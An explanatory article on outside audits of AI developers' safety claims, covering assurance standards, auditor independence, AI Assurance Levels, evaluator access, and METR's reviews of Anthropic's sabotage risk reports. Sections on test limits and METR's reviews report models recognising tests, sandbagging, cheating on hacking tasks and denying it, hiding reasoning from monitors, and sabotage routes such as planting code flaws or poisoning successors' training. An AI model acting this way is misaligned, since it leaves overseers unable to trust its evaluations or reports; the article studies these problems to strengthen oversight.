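# Third-party attestation of AI developers' safety claims, and how several auditors' verdicts are combined

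## What is a third-party attestation of a safety claim?

A third-party attestation is a signed statement by an outside person or organisation, the auditor, that they have checked someone else's claim and found that it does or does not hold. Investors rely on such statements for company accounts, and shoppers rely on them for food and electrical goods. In artificial intelligence (AI), auditors check safety claims, which are a developer's statements about the risk of its models, about its safeguards, or about whether it has kept to its own safety policy.

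Suppose a developer is about to release a model and states in its documentation that "this model cannot reliably help with novel cyberattacks". The developer's staff have run tests and believe the claim, but a hospital that wants to connect the model to its network cannot see those tests, and neither can the hospital's insurer. So the developer hires an auditor, who reads the test records, questions the people who ran the tests, perhaps repeats some tests or designs new ones, and signs a report with a conclusion. The hospital reads the conclusion, and quite possibly nothing else, before deciding whether to connect the model.

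In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders with secure access to non-public information rigorously verify developers' claims. Publishing the tests would be simpler, and would be enough for some claims, but they argue that it will often fall short for the most capable ("frontier") models, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies "grading their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess models and would gain from the demand, but the point about confidentiality holds regardless, because a full description of a model's cyber safeguards is also a guide to getting round them.

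### The parties

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers the checking of almost anything except past financial information. It calls this work an assurance engagement, in which an auditor gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion that raises other people's confidence in a piece of information. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that the AI field should adopt this framework and stop reinventing it, and identifies five roles in it.

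The responsible party is whoever answers for the thing being examined, in this case the model's developer. The measurer or evaluator measures that thing against agreed benchmarks, and may be the developer's own test team or a specialist laboratory. The engaging party commissions the work and agrees its terms. The practitioner is the auditor. The intended users are those who will rely on the report, such as the hospital and its insurer.

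One organisation can hold several of these roles, and a developer often holds the first three at once. An appendix to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the same standard, limits how the roles can be combined. The auditor cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The developer can be an intended user, but not the only one. The engaging party can be almost anyone other than the auditor, including the developer's management or board, a legislature or the intended users. The standard therefore allows a developer to commission its own auditor, but also allows others to commission one.

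Engagements also differ in who does the measuring. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor does it, and the auditor concludes whether the result is free from material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to matter to the readers. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. For the cyberattack claim, the auditor would review the developer's test results in an attestation engagement, and would use the model to attempt attacks in a direct engagement. Both end in a signed statement, which is an attestation in the ordinary sense. But the developer cannot turn a direct engagement into an attestation engagement afterwards by attaching a letter that adopts the auditor's measurements as its own.

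### Making the claim checkable

Before anyone can check the sentence about cyberattacks, someone has to decide what it means. How often must the model succeed before its help counts as reliable? Is an attack novel if it combines two published weaknesses in a new way? Is the model helping a beginner or an experienced team? Are the safeguards on, or has the user already bypassed them with prompts? Two competent auditors who answered these questions differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

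Accountants call the answers criteria. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor should accept the job only if the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers will be able to see them. A set of tasks that covers only decade-old software would not be relevant, and a set that the developer picked because its model was sure to fail every task would not be neutral. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the standard uses customer satisfaction to show how different criteria can give different measurements of the same thing. One company might count the complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months.

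A checkable version of the claim might be that, with its release safeguards on and 50 attempts at each task, the model solves at most 2 of 40 unpublished hacking tasks that take a specialist more than a day. This is much narrower than the original claim, and it does not show that the model is "safe". Brown narrows claims about fairness in the same way. An auditor cannot audit the claim that a hiring system "is fair", but can check whether its selection rates stay balanced across groups within a stated tolerance.

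Good criteria for AI are scarce. For company accounts, recognised bodies have issued criteria that auditors can presume suitable. In AI, by Brown's account, auditors mostly have to use criteria made up for a single engagement, which they must defend as well as apply. When accounting firms audited large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act, they could handle questions about procedure, but each firm had to derive its own criteria for the algorithms' behaviour from the text of the law. Auditors also have no agreed way to decide how many runs make a sufficient sample when a system's output varies from one run to the next. Brown has an interest in praising the accountants' framework, because Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits of AI systems. The admission that the framework still lacks settled criteria and sample sizes for AI is easier to take at face value.

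### Declaration, evaluation, audit, certification

People use these words loosely, and developers have an incentive to let weaker terms be mistaken for stronger ones. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a shared vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, helps to distinguish them.

A safety claim that a developer makes in its own documentation is a declaration, or self-declaration, however senior the person who signs it. Hiring a consultant does not necessarily change that, because ISO/IEC class an outside body's work as first-party, like work by employees, if the developer controls the body and it acts on the developer's behalf.

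A model evaluation is a test that yields a score or a set of observations, such as 3 of 40 tasks solved. A fully independent evaluator can run the test and still give no verdict on the developer's claim, because a verdict also requires deciding whether 3 in 40 amounts to "reliable help". In an audit, the auditor makes that decision by collecting relevant information, which may include test scores, and judging how far the model or the company meets requirements set beforehand. The attestation is the auditor's statement of that judgment. ISO/IEC reserve the word for favourable statements, but a signed finding that a claim fails is at least as useful to the hospital, and it makes sense to call that an attestation too.

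Certification is third-party attestation that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements, so what a certificate shows depends on those requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. Brown points out that a certificate under it shows that a company has the right policies and risk processes, but not how a particular model behaves. A developer with a valid certificate could still make a mistaken safety claim about cyberattacks.

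The ISO/IEC vocabulary also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, while validation confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. This matters because many safety claims are about the future. An auditor can verify that a model failed 38 of 40 tasks last month, but can at most find it plausible that the model will give no useful help to an attacker next month.

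### Levels of assurance and kinds of opinion

Auditors offer different levels of confidence in their conclusions. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, the claim is fairly stated." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and states the conclusion negatively, as in "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is materially wrong."

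For the cyberattack claim, an auditor giving limited assurance might rely on interviews with the test team and a comparison of summary results with those of earlier models. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would want raw transcripts, proof that the testing software worked, and a fresh run of some of the tasks. Under ISAE 3000, a limited assurance report must state that it provides substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance engagement would have. It must also summarise the work done. This summary helps readers because limited assurance covers a wide range, and auditors do not ordinarily put a number on it. At the low end, it raises readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount, and at the high end it falls just short of reasonable assurance.

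How much assurance is enough depends on the consequences if the auditor is wrong. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, the consequences for readers can be so great that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to them. A claim about cyberattacks on hospitals seems to be such a case. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors sample and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale for AI, the AI Assurance Levels, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust from the company.

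At either level, the conclusion takes one of four forms. One is a clean opinion, which accountants call "unmodified". IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, the South African audit regulator's edition of the standard on financial audits, lists the other three, which are modified opinions. Which of these applies depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on how pervasive the effects are.

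| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for the cyberattack claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The claim holds in all material respects | "The model performed within the agreed limits on every group of tasks, and the claim is fairly stated." |
| Qualified | The claim holds except for one material matter, either an error or a gap in the evidence | "Except for attacks on industrial control systems, where the model often succeeded, the claim is fairly stated." |
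| Adverse | The claim is wrong in a way that is both material and pervasive | "The model repeatedly produced working attacks of a new kind, and the claim is not fairly stated." |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap may be both material and pervasive | "The developer did not let us test the final version, and we express no conclusion." |

A developer with something to hide might withhold evidence because a disclaimer can look milder than an adverse opinion. ISAE 3000 partly prevents this. The auditor must turn down the job if the proposed terms restrict the work so much that the auditor already expects to disclaim, unless the law requires the auditor to accept.

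### Independence and the threats to it

An attestation is worth little if the auditor would have signed it whatever the evidence showed. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants goes further, requiring independence of mind and independence in appearance. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances in which a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity or objectivity had suffered. Appearance is a separate requirement because a hospital relying on the attestation can ask who owns shares in the developer but cannot observe the auditor's thinking.

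IESBA sorts the threats into five categories. The definitions are the board's; the AI examples are hypothetical.

- *Self-interest*: a financial or other interest sways the auditor's judgement. An audit firm earns half its revenue from one developer.
- *Self-review*: the auditor has to judge earlier work of its own. The firm that designed the developer's cyberattack tests now reports on whether those tests were adequate.
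- *Advocacy*: the auditor promotes the client's position until its objectivity suffers. It has lobbied legislators on the developer's behalf.
- *Familiarity*: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic. The lead auditor spent four years on the developer's safety team.
- *Intimidation*: pressure, real or perceived, deters the auditor from acting objectively. The developer lets it be known that an adverse report would end the auditor's access to future models.

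A single fact can create several kinds of threat. The large client, for example, creates both a self-interest threat and an intimidation threat. When a threat is too serious to accept, the accountant must remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline or end the work. These duties bind accountants. An AI testing laboratory that wants to report under ISAE 3000 must follow ethical rules at least as demanding and name them in its report, but the standard does not prohibit the laboratory from publishing a verdict under no rules at all.

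### False passes and false alarms

An auditor can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a favourable attestation of a false claim, and a false alarm is an unfavourable attestation of a true one.

Financial auditors plan their work around the false pass. In IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants, "audit risk" depends on the risk that the accounts are materially wrong to begin with and the risk that the auditor fails to detect it. Some auditors put this into mathematical terms, and in the simplest version they multiply:

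*risk of a false pass = chance that the claim is wrong × chance that the auditor misses the error*

The less reliable a developer's own checks are, the smaller the share of wrong claims an auditor can miss. If one in five claims like the developer's is wrong when it reaches the auditor, the auditor can miss at most one wrong claim in twenty to keep false passes down to one engagement in a hundred, since 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If half of such claims were wrong, the auditor could miss at most one in fifty.

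IFAC excludes false alarms from audit risk because it considers the danger "ordinarily insignificant". This is presumably because a company that thinks its auditor has misread the books can produce the documents and argue its case before anyone signs. Dismissing the danger seems too hasty for AI. An auditor who mistakes a fault in the testing software for a dangerous capability could delay a useful model for months, and the people waiting for it may include defenders who would have used it to find and fix weaknesses.

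For a dangerous model, a false pass is still much worse than a false alarm. More testing can usually correct a false alarm, and meanwhile the developer and its customers bear most of the harm. After a false pass, the model reaches attackers and the damage falls on people who had no part in the contract. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can withdraw it. Let *p* be the chance, on the evidence so far, that the claim is false, *H* the harm of a false pass and *A* the harm of a false alarm. Approving the claim does *pH* of harm on average and rejecting it does (1 − *p*)*A*, so the auditor does less harm by rejecting it whenever *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *H*). If a false pass is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 per cent, so an auditor who is 98 per cent sure of the claim should still not approve it.

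Nobody knows the true ratio, and the two errors affect the parties differently. A developer immediately loses sales from a false alarm but may never be harmed by a false pass. The hospital, which cannot repeat the tests, should therefore ask who chose the auditor. If there were several auditors, it should also ask how their verdicts were combined, since a claim that passes by majority may fail if all must agree. Finally, it should ask who besides the developer and the auditors can check the result, because a false pass that no outsider can detect will stand until somebody uses the model for an attack.

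## How does an outside auditor check a developer's claim?

Suppose the developer and the auditor have agreed on the narrow version of the cyberattack claim, that the model, with its release safeguards on, solves at most 2 of 40 unpublished hacking tasks. The auditor must then plan the work, get access to the model, gather evidence, hear the developer's objections and write a conclusion. Auditors of frontier AI have no established procedure for this, so Brundage and colleagues adapt one from ordinary auditing.

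### Planning the test and agreeing access

Before running a test, the auditor writes down what it should measure. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to define the ability precisely, list what the test leaves out and explain why the tasks matter in the real world. Otherwise a test meant to measure hacking ability may measure skill at puzzles instead. Brundage and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor records the questions, the measures and the pass mark before seeing any results, so that nobody can change the pass mark to suit the score.

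The developer and auditor then sign a contract that specifies which versions of the model the auditor may use and for how long, which documents and staff it may consult, and what it may publish. The developer should also promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's test questions, since a model trained on them will look more or less capable than it is. The auditor can plant marked data among the questions to check later whether the developer kept that promise.

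How much access auditors should get is disputed. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues want access to increase with the level of confidence the auditor is supposed to provide, up to and including the weights. Both have a point about security, but a developer that decides what is "necessary" can withhold information that would reveal a problem.

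Restrictions on how an auditor analyzes evidence can weaken an audit even when the auditor sees all of the evidence. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, to use only OpenAI's models to process the full written reasoning of OpenAI's models. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

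If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as evidence against the developer. This is harsher than the accountants' disclaimer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a prototype for assurance reports, instead makes "inadequate access" the lowest of its four ratings. If the auditor gives that rating to any one stage of a system's life cycle, the whole system receives it, however well the other stages are rated.

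### Gathering evidence

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor can rerun the tests, which can show that the reported 2 out of 40 was not a fluke or a coding error. But if the 40 tasks were badly chosen, the rerun will reproduce a misleading score. An assessor can look for that problem by reviewing the method without running anything, though this will miss mistakes in the code. The assessor can also examine the whole argument from test results to the decision to release. The Forum lists flaws that such a review can catch, including circular arguments and treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. But documents describe how safeguards should work, and a reviewer who only reads them may never learn how the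 safeguards work under attack.

In robustness assessments, the assessor uses different methods from the developer's, such as the assessor's own test suites or adversarial testing ("red-teaming"), in which people try to get round the safeguards as an attacker would. If the testers repeatedly get the model to produce a new working attack, they have refuted the claim that it cannot reliably help with one. Failure is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this team did not succeed in the time it had. The Forum accepts that results depend heavily on the testers' skill and that the most dangerous methods might come to light only after release. Failure by several teams using different methods is more reassuring than failure by one.

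Supplementation means outside experts help the developer build or run its own tests. A biologist might design questions about pathogens that the developer's staff could not have written. This can give the developer's claim a stronger basis, but it provides no independent check. It may even count as first-party work, and experts who later audited their own tests would face a self-review threat. So when a developer writes that "external experts were involved in testing", a reader should find out which of the three functions they performed.

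### Objections and the written conclusion

The auditor then shows the developer a draft so that the developer can point out mistakes, such as testing an outdated version or overlooking a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues would confine these exchanges to fixed points in the process, record the developer's objections and the auditor's replies, and send unresolved disputes to arbitration. They also expect developers to fix problems before the auditor publishes. That is good for safety, but unless the final report includes the original findings, readers may see a clean opinion and not realise how much had to be fixed.

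The auditor's report should state its scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusion with any reservations, and the reasoning. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide published by the Canadian government, adds the exact version and settings of the model, any conflicts of interest, and the statistical uncertainty. In the guide's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent on other questions of the same kind. By the same calculation, a model that solves 2 of 40 hacking tasks could plausibly solve from about 1 to 17 per cent of similar tasks. It could therefore pass the agreed test and still be able to solve one in six.

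The public version of an audit report must omit some details, such as methods for bypassing safeguards and test questions that developers could train on. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the developer's board and a summary to the public, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. The costs are rough estimates, and the last row gives the judgement Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

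| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; written reasoning; a few internal documents | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety documents; staff interviews | Full internals of all models; training data; any decision or relevant employee | Tamper-evident logs; weights and deployment settings; short-notice inspections |
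| Methods | Private test suites; limited red-teaming; document review | Repeating some internal tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several teams with no shared dependencies |
| What auditors can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic safeguard failures | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
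| What they cannot | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the internal tests, and the developer followed its release procedure | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Hardware and logs confirm that the developer kept to limits on dangerous fine-tuning |
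| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with major investment soon | Possibly late 2027, with major investment soon |

The example for AAL-1 uses the negative wording of limited assurance, so it is weaker than the developer's claim that the model *cannot* reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At this level the auditor takes most of the developer's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other fields would not call the work an audit.

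They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For a claim about attacks on hospitals, AAL-1 seems too low. Even an AAL-2 auditor must assume that the developer is not actively deceiving anyone and that the sampled areas are typical. AAL-3 removes most of the need for these assumptions, though it still depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

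By their estimate, AAL-2 should have been feasible since the middle of 2026, but voluntary standards still require less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) compares the levels with AEF-1, a voluntary standard that outside evaluators can meet without access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. The comparison also shows that no existing scheme, including AAL-4, has auditors check whether the developer's own staff understand what they have built. This gap will matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because interviewing staff is of little use if they don't know the answers.

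### Abstraction errors

An auditor can correctly assess what they examined and still misjudge the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The first problem is called portfolio blindness. The auditor examines the public chatbot and finds it well controlled, while the developer's engineers use an internal version with far wider permissions. The second, configuration drift, occurs when the model stays the same but its surroundings change. A week after the audit, for example, the developer might connect the model to a new tool or loosen a filter, letting users do things the auditor never tested.

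Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. A model might refuse to plan an attack in a single chat but carry one out when a program splits the work into small, innocent-looking steps and passes each result to the next. Finally, in a boundary mismatch, the auditor studies a well-guarded public interface while the model's weights sit on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

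One proposal is to audit the company as a whole, covering its models and systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This wider scope matters even to a hospital that is connecting only one model to its network, because attackers could steal a different model from the developer's server and use it against the hospital. The hospital would face this threat even if it had connected no model at all. However, a whole-company audit costs more, and a buyer concerned with a single product may not think it needs to know about the developer's internal tools.

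### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but does not define the term in detail. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels and give their own interpretation of how these match three standards named in the Code.

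Access Level 1 corresponds to "best practice" and is, in their reading, the minimum. Evaluators get black-box access, meaning they can query the model and read its outputs, including its written reasoning. They also get versions of the model without safety training, basic information about the model, and at least 20 business days for the evaluation. By comparison, evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

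At Access Level 2, for "the state of the art", evaluators get grey-box access, which lets them see some of the model's workings. They can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and can fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own examples. The probabilities help evaluators study behaviour too rare to show up in a small number of attempts. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 50 attempts has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing it, but a model with millions of users will produce it often. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

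Access Level 3, for "more innovative" methods, is white-box access, which lets evaluators inspect and alter everything that happens inside the model as it works. Researchers have used such methods on models whose weights are public to find harmful behaviour that question-and-answer testing had missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model.

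For access to the model itself, these levels are nearly the same as the first three AALs. Brundage and colleagues require slightly more at the lowest level, where AAL-1 auditors already see some of the raw scores behind the model's choice of words. The main difference is that Charnock and colleagues describe what an evaluator needs to test a model, while an auditor may also have to judge the company. An evaluator with complete white-box access could still be unable to tell whether the developer ignored its own release policy, because that takes internal records and interviews. Documents are also a poor substitute for looking inside the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find with black-box access, even with the full training data.

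An evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators run tests through a controlled connection, or by having evaluators work on site.

### What tests cannot show

Even an auditor with good access mostly observes what a model does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this is enough to check only some claims. An auditor can show by testing that a model has an ability, or that its error rate stays within a stated bound. But no amount of such testing can show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during the test produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

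A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the chance, before testing, that the model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and *c* the chance that a model with such a tendency would conceal it throughout the test. Suppose the test always catches a tendency that the model does not conceal, and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the tendency is there is

*hc* / (*hc* + 1 − *h*)

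If *h* is 10 per cent and concealment is impossible, a clean result lowers the risk to zero. If *c* is one half, the risk falls only to about 5 per cent. If the model would certainly conceal the tendency, the risk stays at 10 per cent. More tests of the same sort help only if they make concealment harder.

Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to look inside the model as well. They cite experiments in which probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, caught at least 95 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They do not think these methods are mature enough to settle the matter alone, and outside auditors rarely have the access needed to use them. An auditor checking the cyberattack claim can therefore show that the model has the ability by getting it to demonstrate it, but must assume that the model tried before concluding from a failed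 test that it lacks the ability.

One reason to doubt that assumption is that a model could recognise a test and deliberately underperform ("sandbagging"), or behave better than it would in use. Models do recognise tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. In more than half of the test attempts, the models wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with less than a quarter in real use.

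Yet they behaved *worse* in the test. Many had guessed wrongly what the test was measuring, and those did especially badly. The study covered only one test, which the researchers could match only roughly to real cases. Still, it suggests that a model that spots a test won't always behave better. An auditor who cannot tell what a model thinks the test is for may get a false alarm as easily as a false pass.

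Scores can also be too high. AISI gave hacking tasks to five leading models and found that all of them tried to cheat, for example by looking up answers online. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models admitted cheating less than half the time when asked. An auditor who counted every solved task without reading the logs would overstate what the models can do.

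Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it gave AI agents internet access during a hacking test because real attackers would have it, and that some of the agents then acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and restricted internet access before resuming most of its work. Such restrictions are necessary, but they make a test less like a real attack and perhaps easier for a model to recognise.

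### Reasoning that auditors can no longer see

Auditors have had one good way to tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is holding back, which is to read the reasoning it writes before answering, but this is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

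Models now solve much harder problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while a recent model solved problems that would take about 40 minutes.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an earlier study by OpenAI and several universities in which none of 13 models could reshape its reasoning on request more than about 15 per cent of the time. AISI has since found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content, although they struggle to do so over very long stretches of text. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often they would do this in ordinary use.

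Reading a model's reasoning can even mislead an auditor. Exame describes a simulation in which one AI model checked another's work for violations. The checking model missed about a fifth of the violations when it saw only the actions, and about half when it also read the reasoning. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped. Auditors should probably keep asking for the reasoning, but a model's innocent explanation is no longer good evidence that it did nothing wrong. This weakens AAL-1 in particular, because an auditor at that level has few other ways to find out why a model failed a task.

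### Changes after the test

A developer may change a model after an auditor has assessed it correctly. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before release, so evaluators who insist on more time may test a version further from the final product. Some changes are improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of adjusting how two models refuse high-risk requests after tests showed that the models had become easier to manipulate. But a change that fixes one weakness can introduce another, and an auditor who tested the earlier version cannot vouch for the new one.

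Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to specify, for every conclusion, the model version, the safety settings, how users access the model, and which changes would require a new check. For the cyberattack claim, the auditor might write that the conclusion no longer applies if the developer gives the model new tools, retrains it or relaxes its filters. The hospital would then know what to ask the developer before relying on a three-month-old report.

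## What have outside auditors of AI developers attested so far?

Few outsiders have published a verdict on a frontier developer's safety claim, and most of those verdicts come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit. It tests what AI models can do on their own and has more recently begun to review developers' written arguments that their models are safe. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published by METR, states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it free access to their models. Critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

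### Anthropic's sabotage claim

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the risk that one of its models, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report puts this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". It considers nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. One of Anthropic's own teams and an outside organization, METR, reviewed the report.

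METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers nearly ten weeks of work, from 20 August to late October. METR read the unredacted report, the draft internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that the model fell below one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and in calls. METR had its own results for Claude models but had collected them earlier for other purposes, so the review was close to what accountants call an attestation engagement.

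Near the start, METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that its verdict would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or reject each one. For example:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability;
- the model had not tried to do badly on tests at any point in its training;
- training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming in its reasoning;
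- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen.

Anthropic's answers are confidential. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic called for volunteers. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is a very weak check. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer models.

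The checklist did lead to one important correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A model that loses reward for writing suspicious thoughts may learn not to write them down, which would make its written reasoning much less useful as evidence of its motives.

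In its summary, METR agreed that "catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low". Anthropic had claimed the risk was "very low", and a table later in the review marks METR as agreeing with that claim too. The difference is probably accidental, but accountants use standard wording for their opinions so that readers don't have to guess whether such differences are intended.

METR also listed its disagreements, calling an issue "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim and "critical" if it was likely to change the main conclusion. It found no critical issues, nine minor ones and three significant ones: the model might hide bad motives without needing to reason about them in writing, it might recognise Anthropic's tests as tests, and Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. An earlier draft had listed 6 significant and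 17 minor issues. Anthropic had resolved many of them by revising its report or supplying more information, but readers of the final review cannot see what they all were.

### Two versions of each review

In 2026, METR published its original reviews alongside the updated ones. Anthropic sent it a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how its staff read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report, so METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its updated review. METR (2026) recommends reading the original review.

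METR again agreed with the main claim, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was now uncertain about one of the four supporting arguments, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial. Some misbehaviour also gave METR doubts. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 attempts at METR's own tasks, against 5 for the previous model, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

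Private information sometimes eased one of METR's concerns while raising another. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks, but it told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

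METR's second review of the year was more critical. Anthropic had claimed a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

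METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that this survey was weak evidence. Three of the 16 employees had first answered that the outcome in question was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of them never directly gave a negative answer, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a less than 50 per cent chance, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 49 per cent. METR also objected that the survey was small, that its wording nudged people towards low answers, and that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

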